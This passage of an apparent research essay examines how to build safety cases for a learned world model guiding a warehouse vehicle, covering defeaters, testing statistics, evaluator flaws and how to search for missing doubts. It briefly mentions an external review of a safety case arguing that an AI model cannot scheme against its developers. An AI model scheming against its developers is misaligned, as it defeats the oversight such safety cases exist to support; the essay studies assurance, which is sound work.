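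A finished case cannot contain an open defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies this rule to a defeater that questions the speed of detection in the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. The developers can defeat the objection, mitigate the problem or accept the objection as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and they can neither eliminate nor mitigate it, the case fails. Once they accept a residual doubt, Assurance 2.0 assesses it as false, so the claims above it can be true again. This is convenient for the calculation, but readers could misread the result. If the warehouse operator accepted the risk that the racks had moved, the top claim could change from "unsupported" to "true" although nobody had looked at the racks.

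### Objections to objections

A defeater can itself be wrong, and one way to refute it is with a second-level defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed light. The positive case divides "the light is OK" into claims about the bulb, the switch and the wiring, with a sideclaim that these are the only things to consider. One defeater for the sideclaim is that a light that works now may soon fail, because the bulb wears out or the switch or wiring fails. A second-level defeater, that the bulb is an LED and will last for years, counters the part of this objection about the bulb.

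The reply examines only the bulb, not the switch or the wiring, so the original objection remains unsupported, and so does the claim that the light is OK. Bloomfield and colleagues would rewrite the case to cover future failures, since the objection has exposed a real omission. They also warn against replies that only deny the objection, such as "It is not true that the light is not OK", which brings the argument back to where it started.

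The same machinery can express an eliminative argument. The author attaches an exact defeater to the warehouse claim: "Version 3.1 fails in at least 1 in 1,000 episodes." The author then lists the reasons it might be true below it, joined by "or" because any one of them would be enough, and tries to refute them all. If the exact defeater is false, the warehouse claim is true.

In the last step, refuting every reason on the list makes the exact defeater false only if the list contains every possible reason. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the inference is invalid in general and needs careful justification. Their published rule for "or" lists is stricter. Taken literally, it leaves the parent claim unsupported even when every item on the list is false, so an author who wants the eliminative conclusion must add the claim that the list is complete. Doubt 6 is about that claim, and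 restructuring the argument in Assurance 2.0 does not resolve it.

### Choosing between the two forms

The main argument for the eliminative form is that it works against confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes, by requiring authors to write down their doubts. This bias undermined the Nimrod safety case. Diemert and colleagues add that conventional notations put little emphasis on doubt and offer no way to express residual risk.

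BlackBerry QNX's experience supports this to some extent. Between 2010 and 2016 the company prepared a series of conventional assurance cases for its operating system, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the same product's 2018 certification it used eliminative induction, and found that this made the case "more honest". This is one company's opinion of its own work, but the company had little commercial reason to look for faults in a format its auditors accepted.

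Bloomfield and Rushby also worry about confirmation bias, but their preferred remedy is to require every step to guarantee its conclusion. Doubts then have "nowhere to hide", they argue, because any gap shows up as a sideclaim that somebody has to justify. They also want to avoid excessive conservatism, which fills cases with unnecessary evidence and can lead to the rejection of good systems. A method that draws its support from refuted doubts seems especially prone to this conservatism, since refuting one more doubt can always make a case look stronger.

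*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why each defeater is on the list, how severe it is and, if it was dismissed, why. For example, an author could add "unless the cameras were switched off" to the warehouse map, refute it in a minute and report five refuted doubts instead of four. A positive case can also be padded with redundant subclaims, but nobody treats the number of subclaims as a measure of support.

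People also disagree about what the reader of a finished case should see. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague who calls an assurance argument "a brief, not a debate". On this view, developers should settle their doubts in advance and then explain clearly why the system is safe. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that evaluators may want to know whether anyone considered the opposite view, and their software can show or hide the old defeaters.

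Diemert and colleagues concede that listing doubts does not cure confirmation bias by itself. It replaces the question of whether the subclaims fully support the claim with the question of whether all doubts have been identified, and a biased author can answer either question too generously. Neither side therefore has an advantage on completeness. Assurance 2.0 is better at forcing the author to state the assumption, although a careful eliminative author will also include it. The keypad map, for example, includes the doubt that someone may have missed a design error.

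For a learned world model, the eliminative form seems the more natural starting point. A positive argument is strongest when engineers can explain, component by component, why a system works. A trained network has no parts with written specifications that would explain why its forecasts are right, so a positive case for the warehouse model consists mostly of doubts restated as positive claims, as the example above showed. Bloomfield and Rushby's strict treatment of sideclaims is still worth borrowing. Nobody has compared the two forms on a learned world model, so this preference is based only on how the written arguments look.

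The choice makes the most practical difference while some doubts are still open. Nobody has yet checked the warehouse's layout or defended the list of doubts, so Assurance 2.0 assesses the top claim as "unsupported", as it would have before the first test. The confidence map shows that four doubts are gone and names the two that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, allow probabilities to help with trade-offs between cost and confidence, but keep the logical verdict and the examination of objections as the primary criteria. Diemert and colleagues consider it impractical to demand zero residual doubt, because real systems almost always have some. The map is more useful to an engineer planning the next tests, but a manager deciding whether the vehicle may drive among people should heed the "unsupported" verdict, because a model that has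 passed four checks can still fail if somebody moves a rack.

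## The main doubts about a learned world model and the evidence against each

A test refutes a doubt only if the result would probably have been different had the doubt been justified. Judging that requires knowing how the suspected error arises. Wang and colleagues divide a world model's working cycle into stages: incoming data, the internal state, the predictions, the planner's choice, the executed action and the records used for further training. They assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. A collision can look the same whether the model lost track of a person or the brakes responded late, but testing these two explanations requires different evidence.

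### Wrong reference data

The recorded positions used to score a forecast may be wrong. If the warehouse's ceiling cameras report each position 0.2 seconds late, someone walking at 1.5 m per second appears 0.3 m behind their actual position. A forecast that is 0.6 m off can then score as 0.3 m off and pass.

An error is harder to notice when it affects both the forecasts and the reference positions they are compared with. If the same cameras supply the model's input and the reference positions, and they place everyone 0.6 m too far to the left, the forecasts will match the reference, but the vehicle will avoid the wrong spot.

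Recorded actions can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues warn that when a safety system overrides the planner, the log must show both what the planner proposed and what the vehicle did. Suppose the planner chose to drive on, an emergency brake stopped the vehicle, and the log kept only the planner's choice. Driving towards a person would then appear to end with a stationary vehicle and nobody hurt. A model trained on such records would learn to predict that outcome, and a test scored against them would mark the prediction as correct.

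The operator can check the cameras against a separate instrument, such as a laser scanner. The check has to include moving people, because a timing error does not change the measured position of a parked vehicle. The check does not show whether the cameras are accurate in corners the scanner did not cover.

The reference's error rate also has to be far lower than the failure rate in question. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot world models, used two AI models to judge from video whether robots had completed their tasks. The two agreed on 90.1% of the videos, and an expert settled the rest. People who audited a sample of the agreed labels concurred with 97% of them. On videos from a conventional simulator, which records success itself, the video labels matched the simulator's record 99.8% of the time. This is good enough to compare robots that fail in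 a third of their attempts, but even a 99.8% match leaves two disagreements in 1,000, twice the failure rate that the warehouse claim allows.

### Too few independent tests

A model can also pass a test by luck. Suppose version 3.1 fails in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, which is just enough to make the warehouse claim false. It would still get through 1,000 independent episodes without a failure about 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), so 1,000 straight successes are weak evidence for the claim.

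To reduce the chance of such a lucky pass to 1%, the operator needs a number of episodes n for which

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9, so the test needs 4,603 independent episodes without a failure. A model with a higher failure rate would be less likely to pass. Passing the test does not make the claim 99% probable, because its probability also depends on how plausible it was before the test.

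The calculation is correct only if the scoring detects every failure. If the cameras miss one failure in ten, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 appears as 0.9 in 1,000, and the required number rises to 5,115.

It also assumes that the forecasts are independent, but consecutive forecasts are not. At ten forecasts per second, the vehicle would collect 4,603 in less than eight minutes. Most would concern the same few people in the same aisle and the same light, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians often approximate the effective number of observations by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten forecasts per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, the divisor is 9.1, so 4,603 forecasts carry about as much information as 506 independent ones.

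The simplest remedy is to count one randomly chosen forecast from each separate encounter. If the vehicle has 200 encounters a day, the test takes a little over 23 days. Even separate encounters are not fully independent if the same worker causes half of them or if they all depend on one badly aligned camera. Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about one of their own results, which rests on 420 comparisons that reuse the same 60 test pairs.

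### Gaps in coverage

The 4,603 episodes support the claim only if they resemble the ones in which the model will be used. Suppose version 3.1 misplaces one in five kneeling people. If people kneel in 1 of every 1,000 episodes in December, this weakness adds only 0.2 failures per 1,000, and the claim can still be true. If stock-taking in January raises that share to 1 in 100, the weakness adds 2 failures per 1,000 and the claim is false, even though the model and its December results are the same.

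Training data needs to cover actions as well as scenes. If no driver ever reversed through a loading bay, thousands of recordings of that bay do not show what happens when a vehicle does. The model then has to extrapolate, and the planner treats the extrapolation like any other forecast.

To gather evidence against this doubt, the operator can sort the planner's queries and the test episodes by location, crowding, speed and manoeuvre, and look for combinations that occur in use but rarely in the tests. This is the evidence behind doubt 4 on the warehouse map. These four features may not be the right ones, because two episodes can match on all of them and differ in something nobody recorded, such as a wet floor.

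Learned world models can understate how much a small change in a scene affects a robot's success. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical simulated scenes in which a robot's success rate differed sharply. In one pair, moving a cup by 4 cm reduced success from 100% to zero. They then ran the same robot policies on 60 such pairs in seven learned world models, which understated the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons. In the simulator, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced one policy's success from 100% to zero. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. A test that samples conditions coarsely could miss such sharp changes, and a learned model is a poor tool for finding them.

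World models can still be accurate in some unfamiliar conditions. Choromanski and colleagues used image-editing software to add new backgrounds, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects to pictures of a robot's workspace. They ran the robot's policy inside their video model from these edited pictures, then rebuilt the scenes with real props. For their best policy, the model correctly ranked the four kinds of change by how much they hurt performance, and predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The predicted rates were consistently too low. Physical trials were needed to find out how well the model extrapolated, so the result supports testing models in unfamiliar conditions rather than assuming they are accurate there.

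### Hidden and merged states

A model's internal state can omit something important, such as a person standing behind a rack. If histories with and without the person lead to the same internal state, the model will make the same forecast for both, and at least one forecast will be wrong.

Ordinary prediction tests are bad at detecting such mergers because different states often have the same immediate consequences. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, the 2024 study of Manhattan taxi rides, illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random names a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. They checked whether a model accepted the same onward routes after two routes that led to the same intersection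 and had the same destination. Their best model's next turns were almost always legal, but it failed this test for half of the states.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. The formulas fitted to its outputs on five samples of solar systems all differed, and none was Newton's law. Their results with networks trained on the board game Othello suggest a possible explanation. One of these networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly but in a way that left the legal moves right, so it had kept the distinctions that its original task rewarded.

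These results seemed to show that accurate sequence predictors can lack a coherent model of their world. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) examined the inside of the best Manhattan network and found an accurate street map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited that activity to change the taxi's represented position to one next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move fitted the new position in more than half of the trials, so the map was guiding its choices.

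The failures instead occurred because the signal for the current position weakened on long, unusual rides, and the network confused that position with other intersections. Beckmann and colleagues re-examined 146 pairs of routes from the onward-route test and found that the network had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. The errors came later, as the onward routes took the ride into unfamiliar territory.

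This correction changes the explanation for the network's errors more than it changes whether someone should rely on the network. The network still made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides with forced detours, and a correct map does not help a passenger if the network tracks its position on the map incorrectly. Finding the right information inside a model also does not prove that the model uses it to make predictions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess-playing networks with legal games designed to provoke illegal moves, and found that the board positions readable from inside the networks had only a limited causal connection to their predictions. Teleportation-style edits are better evidence than a readout alone, but so far they have been tested only in a world with a finite number of places and no chance events.

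The warehouse needs paired tests, in which staff stage two episodes that end with the same camera view, one with a person behind the rack and one without, and check that the forecasts differ in the right way. Passing these tests refutes the doubt only for the hiding places and durations tried. The model could still fail when someone stays hidden for longer, or when two people go behind the rack and one comes out. If a person was already there before any sensor could see them, no internal state could have retained them, so the operator needs another sensor or a planner that slows down at blind corners.

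### Error that grows over a rollout

When a model builds a forecast step by step from its own predictions, in what is called a rollout, an early error becomes part of the input for every later step. Let e be the largest error the model adds in one step, and L the factor by which an existing error can grow in one step. After one step the error is at most e, after two steps at most e + Le, and after H steps at most

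e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

provided L is not exactly 1, in which case the limit is simply He. Suppose the warehouse model makes its two-second forecast in 20 steps of a tenth of a second, with a one-step error of at most 1 cm. The result depends heavily on L:

| Growth factor L | Largest possible error after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 m |
| 1.0 | 0.20 m |
| 1.1 | 0.57 m |
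| 1.2 | 1.87 m |

With L = 1.1, an error of 1 cm per step can grow to 0.57 m, enough to make the warehouse claim false. This is an upper limit, so the model may still satisfy the claim, but one-step accuracy of 1 cm cannot establish it by itself. At the same growth rate, the developers would have to reduce the one-step error to below 0.87 cm or stop after 18 steps, when the limit is 0.46 m.

A growth factor above 1 is realistic around people. If someone is walking towards the end of a rack, a difference of a few centimetres may change whether the model predicts a left or right turn, and the two predictions quickly diverge. The bound is also hard to apply to a trained network. It needs values of e and L that hold in every state the rollout passes through, including states that occur only in the model's predictions, but tests measure errors only at the points tested.

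The warehouse tests avoid this problem by comparing the full two-second forecasts with what happened, so the measured error already includes any growth. They don't show what happens if the planner starts chaining forecasts beyond two seconds. An accurate forecast may also be too short. If a loaded vehicle needs three seconds to stop, a correct two-second forecast can show a clear path when a collision is already unavoidable.

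Developers can also train a model to remain stable over many steps. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that such training made a model's scores for three robot policies follow their real performance more closely. But the tasks were easier in both the old and the new model than in reality. The comparison also used only five real runs for each combination of policy and task, which is too few to provide much evidence about rare failures.

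### Planners that exploit optimistic errors

The risk that a planner picks a plan the model overrates grows with the number of plans it considers. Suppose the model mistakes 1% of dangerous plans for safe ones. If the planner considers 100 dangerous plans and these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the safe plans are slower, the planner may well pick a dangerous plan that looks safe.

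Robot world models appear to predict success too often. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions specified that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model produced a clean video of the robot lifting it. The paper attributes this to training data that contained mostly successful attempts.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency. The researchers altered recordings of successful robot actions, for instance by making the gripper let go too early, and ran the altered versions in a simulator to see which failed. A released world model predicted success for 79% of the 484 failures. The threshold between predicted failure and predicted success was 0.5, but the model rated successful actions on average only 0.002 higher than failing ones, so a planner relying on its ratings could hardly have told them apart.

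They then trained the model further on altered actions whose outcomes they had verified. The share of failures it mistook for successes fell to 30%, and the average gap in ratings rose to 0.28. Three repeat runs did less well, bringing the average share to 38%. In a test with a real robot arm moving a cup, a model further trained only on successful demonstrations produced predictions that looked more like success for 27 of 30 failing actions. With the new training data, this happened for 10 of 30, and for 12 of 30 in a second training run.

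However, the improved model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful actions in the simulator, compared with 31% after ordinary further training. On another set of tasks, the released model mistook only 2.5% of failures for successes, but it also predicted failure for 99.7% of the successes. A developer who reports only that a model mistakes fewer failures for successes may have made it predict failure for everything.

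The best evidence against exploitation comes from running the actual planner at its normal search strength, carrying out the plans it selects and comparing predictions with outcomes. Random or human-chosen actions are a poor substitute because nothing steers them toward the model's mistakes. The warehouse tests meet this condition because the claim covers the actions the planner selects. They would no longer meet it if engineers let the planner compare 10,000 candidates instead of 100, even if the model stayed the same.

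An attacker may search for the model's errors or create new ones by tampering with its training data, sensors or updates. Wang and colleagues stress that withstanding random disturbances is little evidence that a system will withstand someone who adapts to its defences. The argument therefore needs separate evidence about who could interfere with the system and what skilled adversaries found when they tested it.

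### Overconfident uncertainty

One defence against exploitation is to make the planner avoid plans whose outcomes the model predicts with high uncertainty. This works only if the model's uncertainty estimates are high where its predictions are likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues distinguish a model that makes a wrong forecast with high confidence from a planner that chooses a plan even though the model correctly marked its outcome as uncertain. Fixing the first problem requires better uncertainty estimates, while fixing the second requires a better planner.

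The usual way to check a model's uncertainty estimates is to measure calibration, which compares stated confidence with how often the model is right. If the warehouse model draws a region around each person that should contain them 95% of the time, the operator counts how often it does. But good calibration on average can hide dangerous failures in particular places. Suppose the region contains the person in all 950 episodes from quiet aisles and in none of the 50 from the loading bay. The overall figure is exactly 95%, but the uncertainty estimate is useless in the loading bay, where it matters most.

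The operator therefore has to collect evidence against overconfidence separately from each kind of situation that matters, and from the plans the planner chose. Checking whether more than 99.9% of the model's confident predictions are right takes as many independent episodes as checking the warehouse claim, and the operator would have to repeat the check for the loading bay, the aisles and the blind corners.

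Another common method is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This can show where the data are consistent with different answers. But if all the models were trained on logs in which nobody knelt, they may all make the same wrong forecast. Wang and colleagues cite research on learning from fixed datasets in which unreliable uncertainty estimates made performance worse.

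The warehouse claim is about predicted positions, so it can be true even if the model is overconfident. But if the planner uses the model's confidence to decide when to slow down, overconfidence becomes a separate doubt, and the operator needs another claim about that confidence.

### Evaluators that share the system's faults

When a world model is used to test another system, the main danger is that both are wrong about the same things. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous choice in 1% of episodes, and a simulated test misses 1% of dangerous choices. If the two faults are unrelated, a dangerous choice goes undetected in 1 in 10,000 episodes, but if the same gap in the training data causes both, the rate may be 1 in 100. Shared training data, network components or sensors can each have this effect.

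The most direct evidence comes from running the same policies in the world model and in reality. Choromanski and colleagues did this for eight versions of a robot policy, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Their whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. Human judges scored eight-second videos from the world model. The model ranked the eight versions well, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated in the same 90 sessions.

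These correlations are impressive, but they show only that simulated and real success rates rise and fall together. A simulator that reported exactly half of every policy's true success rate would have a correlation of 1. A developer could use it to choose between two policies, but not to judge whether either was safe enough. The third study also replayed actions recorded in the real sessions. Those actions already reflected each policy's reactions to real events, so the study didn't test whether the world model's predictions would lead to the same reactions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, but it drew its starting positions from the range used to train the simulator, where a shared gap in the data is least likely to show.

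Zhang and colleagues found much weaker agreement when they compared how policies fail. They ran five policies on 20 two-armed robot tasks, 50 times each, in a conventional simulator and in seven learned world models. The best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's, but its correlation for the stage of the task at which each policy failed was only 0.052. Chance variation does not explain these low correlations, because two separate runs of the conventional simulator had correlations of 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for failure stages. In one task, a policy failed in 66% of attempts while picking up the smallest block and in 16% while putting a block down. In one world model, the figures were 6% and 46%, so developers relying on it would have worked on the wrong skill.

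These experiments used a simulator as the reference, so they do not directly contradict the high correlations with real robots. Averaging probably also explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues calculated correlations within each task. A leaderboard combines many tasks, so an error that favours a policy in one task can cancel an error that penalizes it in another. A warehouse operator cares about particular failures and should therefore give more weight to the per-task comparison.

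An evaluator's reliability can also depend on how its users run it. Video models generate each picture in several refinement steps, and using fewer steps saves time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three robot policies inside five world models. With only two steps, the models trained only to reconstruct images reversed the real ranking of two of the policies. Evidence gathered with more steps therefore does not automatically apply to runs with fewer, and any claim of accuracy should state the number of steps as well as the model version.

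A flawed evaluator is still useful for finding problems, because each simulated failure gives engineers something specific to check in reality. Choromanski and colleagues searched their video model for unsafe behavior and found a robot that touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and another that closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. They rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. Simulated successes don't give engineers a specific problem to check, and more of them will not reveal a blind spot that the evaluator and the policy share.

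## Judging whether the list of doubts is complete enough

Doubt 6 on the warehouse map, that not every way of being wrong was identified, belongs in every eliminative argument. Suppose an author lists n ways in which a claim could be false, D₁ to Dₙ. Then

claim is false ⇒ D₁ or D₂ or … or Dₙ or U

where U stands for everything the author left out. Refuting D₁ to Dₙ leaves "if the claim is false, U is true", so the claim follows only if U is false as well. Eliminative argumentation offers no guarantee of that. As *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* points out, engineers who use it may still fail to identify all the relevant defeaters.

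An author can make any list exhaustive by adding "or for some other reason", but nobody can design a test for that item. Sometimes the subject provides a complete list, as in the example of the four-block program, where anyone can count the blocks. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) contrasts such lists of components with lists of hazards, where engineers have no definitive enumeration and may overlook an item. Even checking each part on a complete list may not be enough, since an aeroplane can be unsafe although its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe.

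### Why learned models make the list harder to finish

According to Rushby, assurance depends on considering every possible contingency, so engineers must be able to know and list the possibilities. Designers of commercial aircraft make conservative choices to keep this feasible. Machine-learned software with an opaque internal structure and busy roads where other drivers behave unexpectedly both make it much harder.

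A hand-written tracking program might contain a rule that deletes a person from its records after three seconds out of sight. An engineer who reads the rule will ask what happens to someone hidden for four seconds. A trained network may also lose track of hidden people, but engineers can't find the time limit by reading its design, and the limit may vary with the lighting or the number of other people around. They have to discover such weaknesses by watching the network fail, studying its training data or guessing.

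The warehouse claim does not require a list of every weakness. Suppose version 3.1 misplaces people who carry ladders, and nobody has thought of this. If it causes a failure in at least 1 in 1,000 ordinary episodes, the test of 4,603 independent episodes has at least a 99% chance of including one. The failure counts whether or not anyone predicted its cause. If an unlisted weakness makes the claim false but the test is still passed, either the operator was unlucky or the test results did not reflect ordinary use, for instance because nobody carried a ladder in December or because the cameras scored those episodes wrongly. The people searching for missing doubts should therefore concentrate on reasons why a passed test might be misleading.

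Rushby distinguishes "graduated" from "noetic" defeat. In graduated defeat, some doubt always remains because testing only samples the possible situations, but engineers can reduce it by testing more. In noetic defeat, something wrong or missing, such as a faulty scoring method, undermines the whole basis for the evidence. More tests do not help against this, so a single overlooked noetic defeater can make a large body of evidence worthless.

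### Replies to the problem of unknown doubts

The warehouse map omits a doubt about how the supplier chose version 3.1. Suppose the operator has refuted doubts 1 to 5 but never asked about this, and the supplier put 20 candidate versions through the December test and delivered one that passed. If every candidate fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 episodes, each has a 1% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so the test is much weaker evidence than the operator believes.

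Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that most people find it disturbing, when they first meet the method, that someone can always raise another doubt. They reply that every safety case is open to revision when new information appears. At some point people decide that they have resolved enough doubts, and a confidence map lets reviewers see this decision. Once the operator learns about the 20 candidates, the map shows that the new doubt belongs under the rule that leads from the tests to the claim. Until then, the map looks the same as one with nothing missing. The reply is right about revision, but it doesn't help the operator decide when to stop searching for doubts.

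Rushby takes a stricter standard, indefeasibility, from the theory of knowledge. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, Alice sees a clock that reads two and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her true belief, but she would no longer have that reason if she learned that the clock had stopped. A belief is *indefeasible* if no fact would undermine the reason for it in this way. Rushby calls an assurance case indefeasible when no new information would make us retract our belief in it or, "more realistically", when we cannot imagine any that would.

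These two wordings give different answers for unknown doubts. The operator who never thought about the supplier's selection cannot imagine the information that would change the verdict, and so meets the realistic standard but not the ideal one. A less imaginative team would meet the realistic standard even sooner, so what counts as unimaginable has to depend on people other than those who wrote the argument.

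Critics might say that indefeasibility invites reviewers to raise endless far-fetched defeaters. Rushby replies that such objections are easy to dismiss in a finished case, because its authors have already considered them and recorded why they fail. His reply suggests a practical test. The operator gives the claim to new reviewers, collects their objections and checks how many the file already covers. If several credible objections are new, the list of doubts is not finished.

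The remaining reply is to make completeness a separate claim, the sideclaim introduced with Assurance 2.0, and support it with evidence. For a list of hazards, Rushby would accept evidence about the method of analysis, how diligently people applied it and how well it has worked before. He compares the difficulty with a problem that the philosopher Carl Hempel raised about scientific laws. A metal bar expands in proportion to the change in temperature, unless an unyielding material encases part of it or someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no end. An author can admit that there may be exceptions not listed. Rushby prefers to assert that the stated assumptions are sufficient and tell reviewers that "this is where we make our stand".

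For the warehouse, the sideclaim might be "No doubt missing from this list would, if true, overturn the conclusion that version 3.1 fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes." This is false in the example, and writing it down doesn't reveal why, but it does require the operator to describe how it searched for doubts. A reviewer who reads that description may notice that nobody interviewed the supplier. The explicit sideclaim is therefore the most useful of these replies, although it can't expose a doubt that neither authors nor reviewers think of. The operator can also assign the sideclaim a probability, as a later section explains.

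### Searching along the path of the data

One established way to search for doubts is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to the hazards that could cause them. They then look for control actions that could create those hazards and write constraints to prevent them. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too briefly.

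*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that helps engineers with hazard analysis. The controllers in the analysis include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a tampered system description that steers the results, and a report sent out with unresolved errors. Most of these concern records and procedures, which people can easily overlook when they think only about whether a model's answers are right.

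The same approach should suit a world model, though nobody appears to have published such an analysis. The analysts would follow the data from the sensors to the forecast, the planner and the test log, and ask at each link what happens if something is missing, wrong, late or out of date. In the invented warehouse, this might produce the following doubts:

| Link | Question | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
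| Sensors to model | What if a reading arrives late? | The forecast starts from where people stood a moment ago |
| Model to planner | What if no new forecast arrives? | The planner reuses an old forecast that no test has scored |
| Cameras to test log | What if an episode is missing? | The log omits episodes in which the cameras lost a person, along with any failures in them |
| Test log to supplier | What if someone uses the results for another purpose? | The supplier chose version 3.1 because it passed this very test |

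The last row contains the doubt about the 20 candidates. Analysts would find this doubt only if their diagram showed the test results going back to the supplier, so an error in the diagram can leave a doubt off the list.

In a NASA presentation, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) ask whether searching for defeaters adds anything to ordinary safety analysis. Some published defeaters are failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which a safety analysis should find anyway. Graydon and Lehman note that nobody has established how much value the extra search adds, or at what cost. For a world model, most of the extra value probably comes from doubts about the evidence. A conventional analysis of how the vehicle might hit someone would not necessarily cover how the supplier selected the software.

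### Checklists, other people and past incidents

A checklist can remind people of doubts that do not appear on any diagram. Gohar and Hunter propose seven categories of doubt: faulty reasoning, operating context, validity of evidence, requirements, system structure, adversaries and uncertainty. Their examples mostly concern small drones, but many carry over to world models. In one example, the argument relies on a machine-learning model to predict the wind, and a defeater is that the model's training data left out wind patterns around tall buildings. The equivalent for a warehouse model would be training data that left out the loading bay.

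The taxonomy's categories come from six safety arguments in ten papers. The paper that presents it warns that relying on existing literature can reinforce familiar patterns and overlook new risks. Fixed categories may also limit their users' imagination. The taxonomy includes an entry for "unknown unknowns", but it only reminds readers that such things exist.

A different team may notice assumptions that the argument's writers took for granted. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to scheme against its developers. Two reviewers each searched a separate branch for defeaters, then criticized each other's work. Among other faults, they found an incomplete top claim, missing justifications for inferences and unresolved defeaters. Dividing the work this way saves effort,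 but nobody can compare what two people independently found in the same branch. An operator who wants that comparison should have both teams search the whole argument and keep their lists separate until they finish.

The reviewers' independence matters more than their number. Everyone involved in the Nimrod safety case, for example, shared the same mistaken assumption. Rushby recommends reviewers with different points of view. For the warehouse, this could mean someone who trains such models and someone who drives a forklift there. The driver might know that workers take a shortcut through the loading bay when it rains.

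Incident records can reveal causes of failure that nobody imagined beforehand. The operator can collect emergency stops, near misses and staff complaints from its own site and from others that use the same model. These records can also be used to test the search for doubts. Suppose a team draws up its list without seeing 20 incident reports from another warehouse, and the list covers the causes of 17. The search missed the other 3, and Rushby would attach this kind of evidence about past effectiveness to the sideclaim. But an incident is recorded only if somebody or something notices it. If a vehicle narrowly misses a person its sensors never detected, and that person was looking the other way, there will be no report.

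The team should keep dismissed suggestions in the file. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the assumption behind each judgment, so that reviewers can reconsider it if circumstances change. If the operator dismissed the ladder doubt because "nobody uses ladders here", reviewers would need to reconsider that entry before a week of roof repairs.

### Language models that propose doubts

Several groups have asked language models to suggest defeaters. The early studies used models now far out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) put 22 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Some tested its knowledge of eliminative argumentation, such as which types of defeater exist, and others asked for sample claims and defeaters. Two researchers rated the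 answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. This shows that the model knew the notation, but not that it could find a gap in a real argument.

The follow-up, *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, used nine fragments of two published cases from the nuclear and aviation domains. The researchers varied whether the model received background information and an example, and called the quality of the results "relatively moderate". Graydon and Lehman describe a similar experiment, in which a language model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Those who ran it reported that the model "completely identified more than half of all defeaters".

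Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers published before the models' training cutoff, so a model may have reproduced text from its training data. A further problem for judging completeness is that these experiments compared the model's suggestions with defeaters that people had already found, so a match does not show that the model would find defeaters that people had missed.

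Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, came closer to measuring this. They had GPT-4 generate 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters, about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. In a later user study, summarized in a talk by Viger (2025), eight practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their own cases. People found some defeaters that the model missed (about 23%), and the model found some that people missed (about 30%). Viger does not state what these are percentages of, so they cannot be used to calculate the overlap, but they suggest that using both people and the model is better than using either alone.

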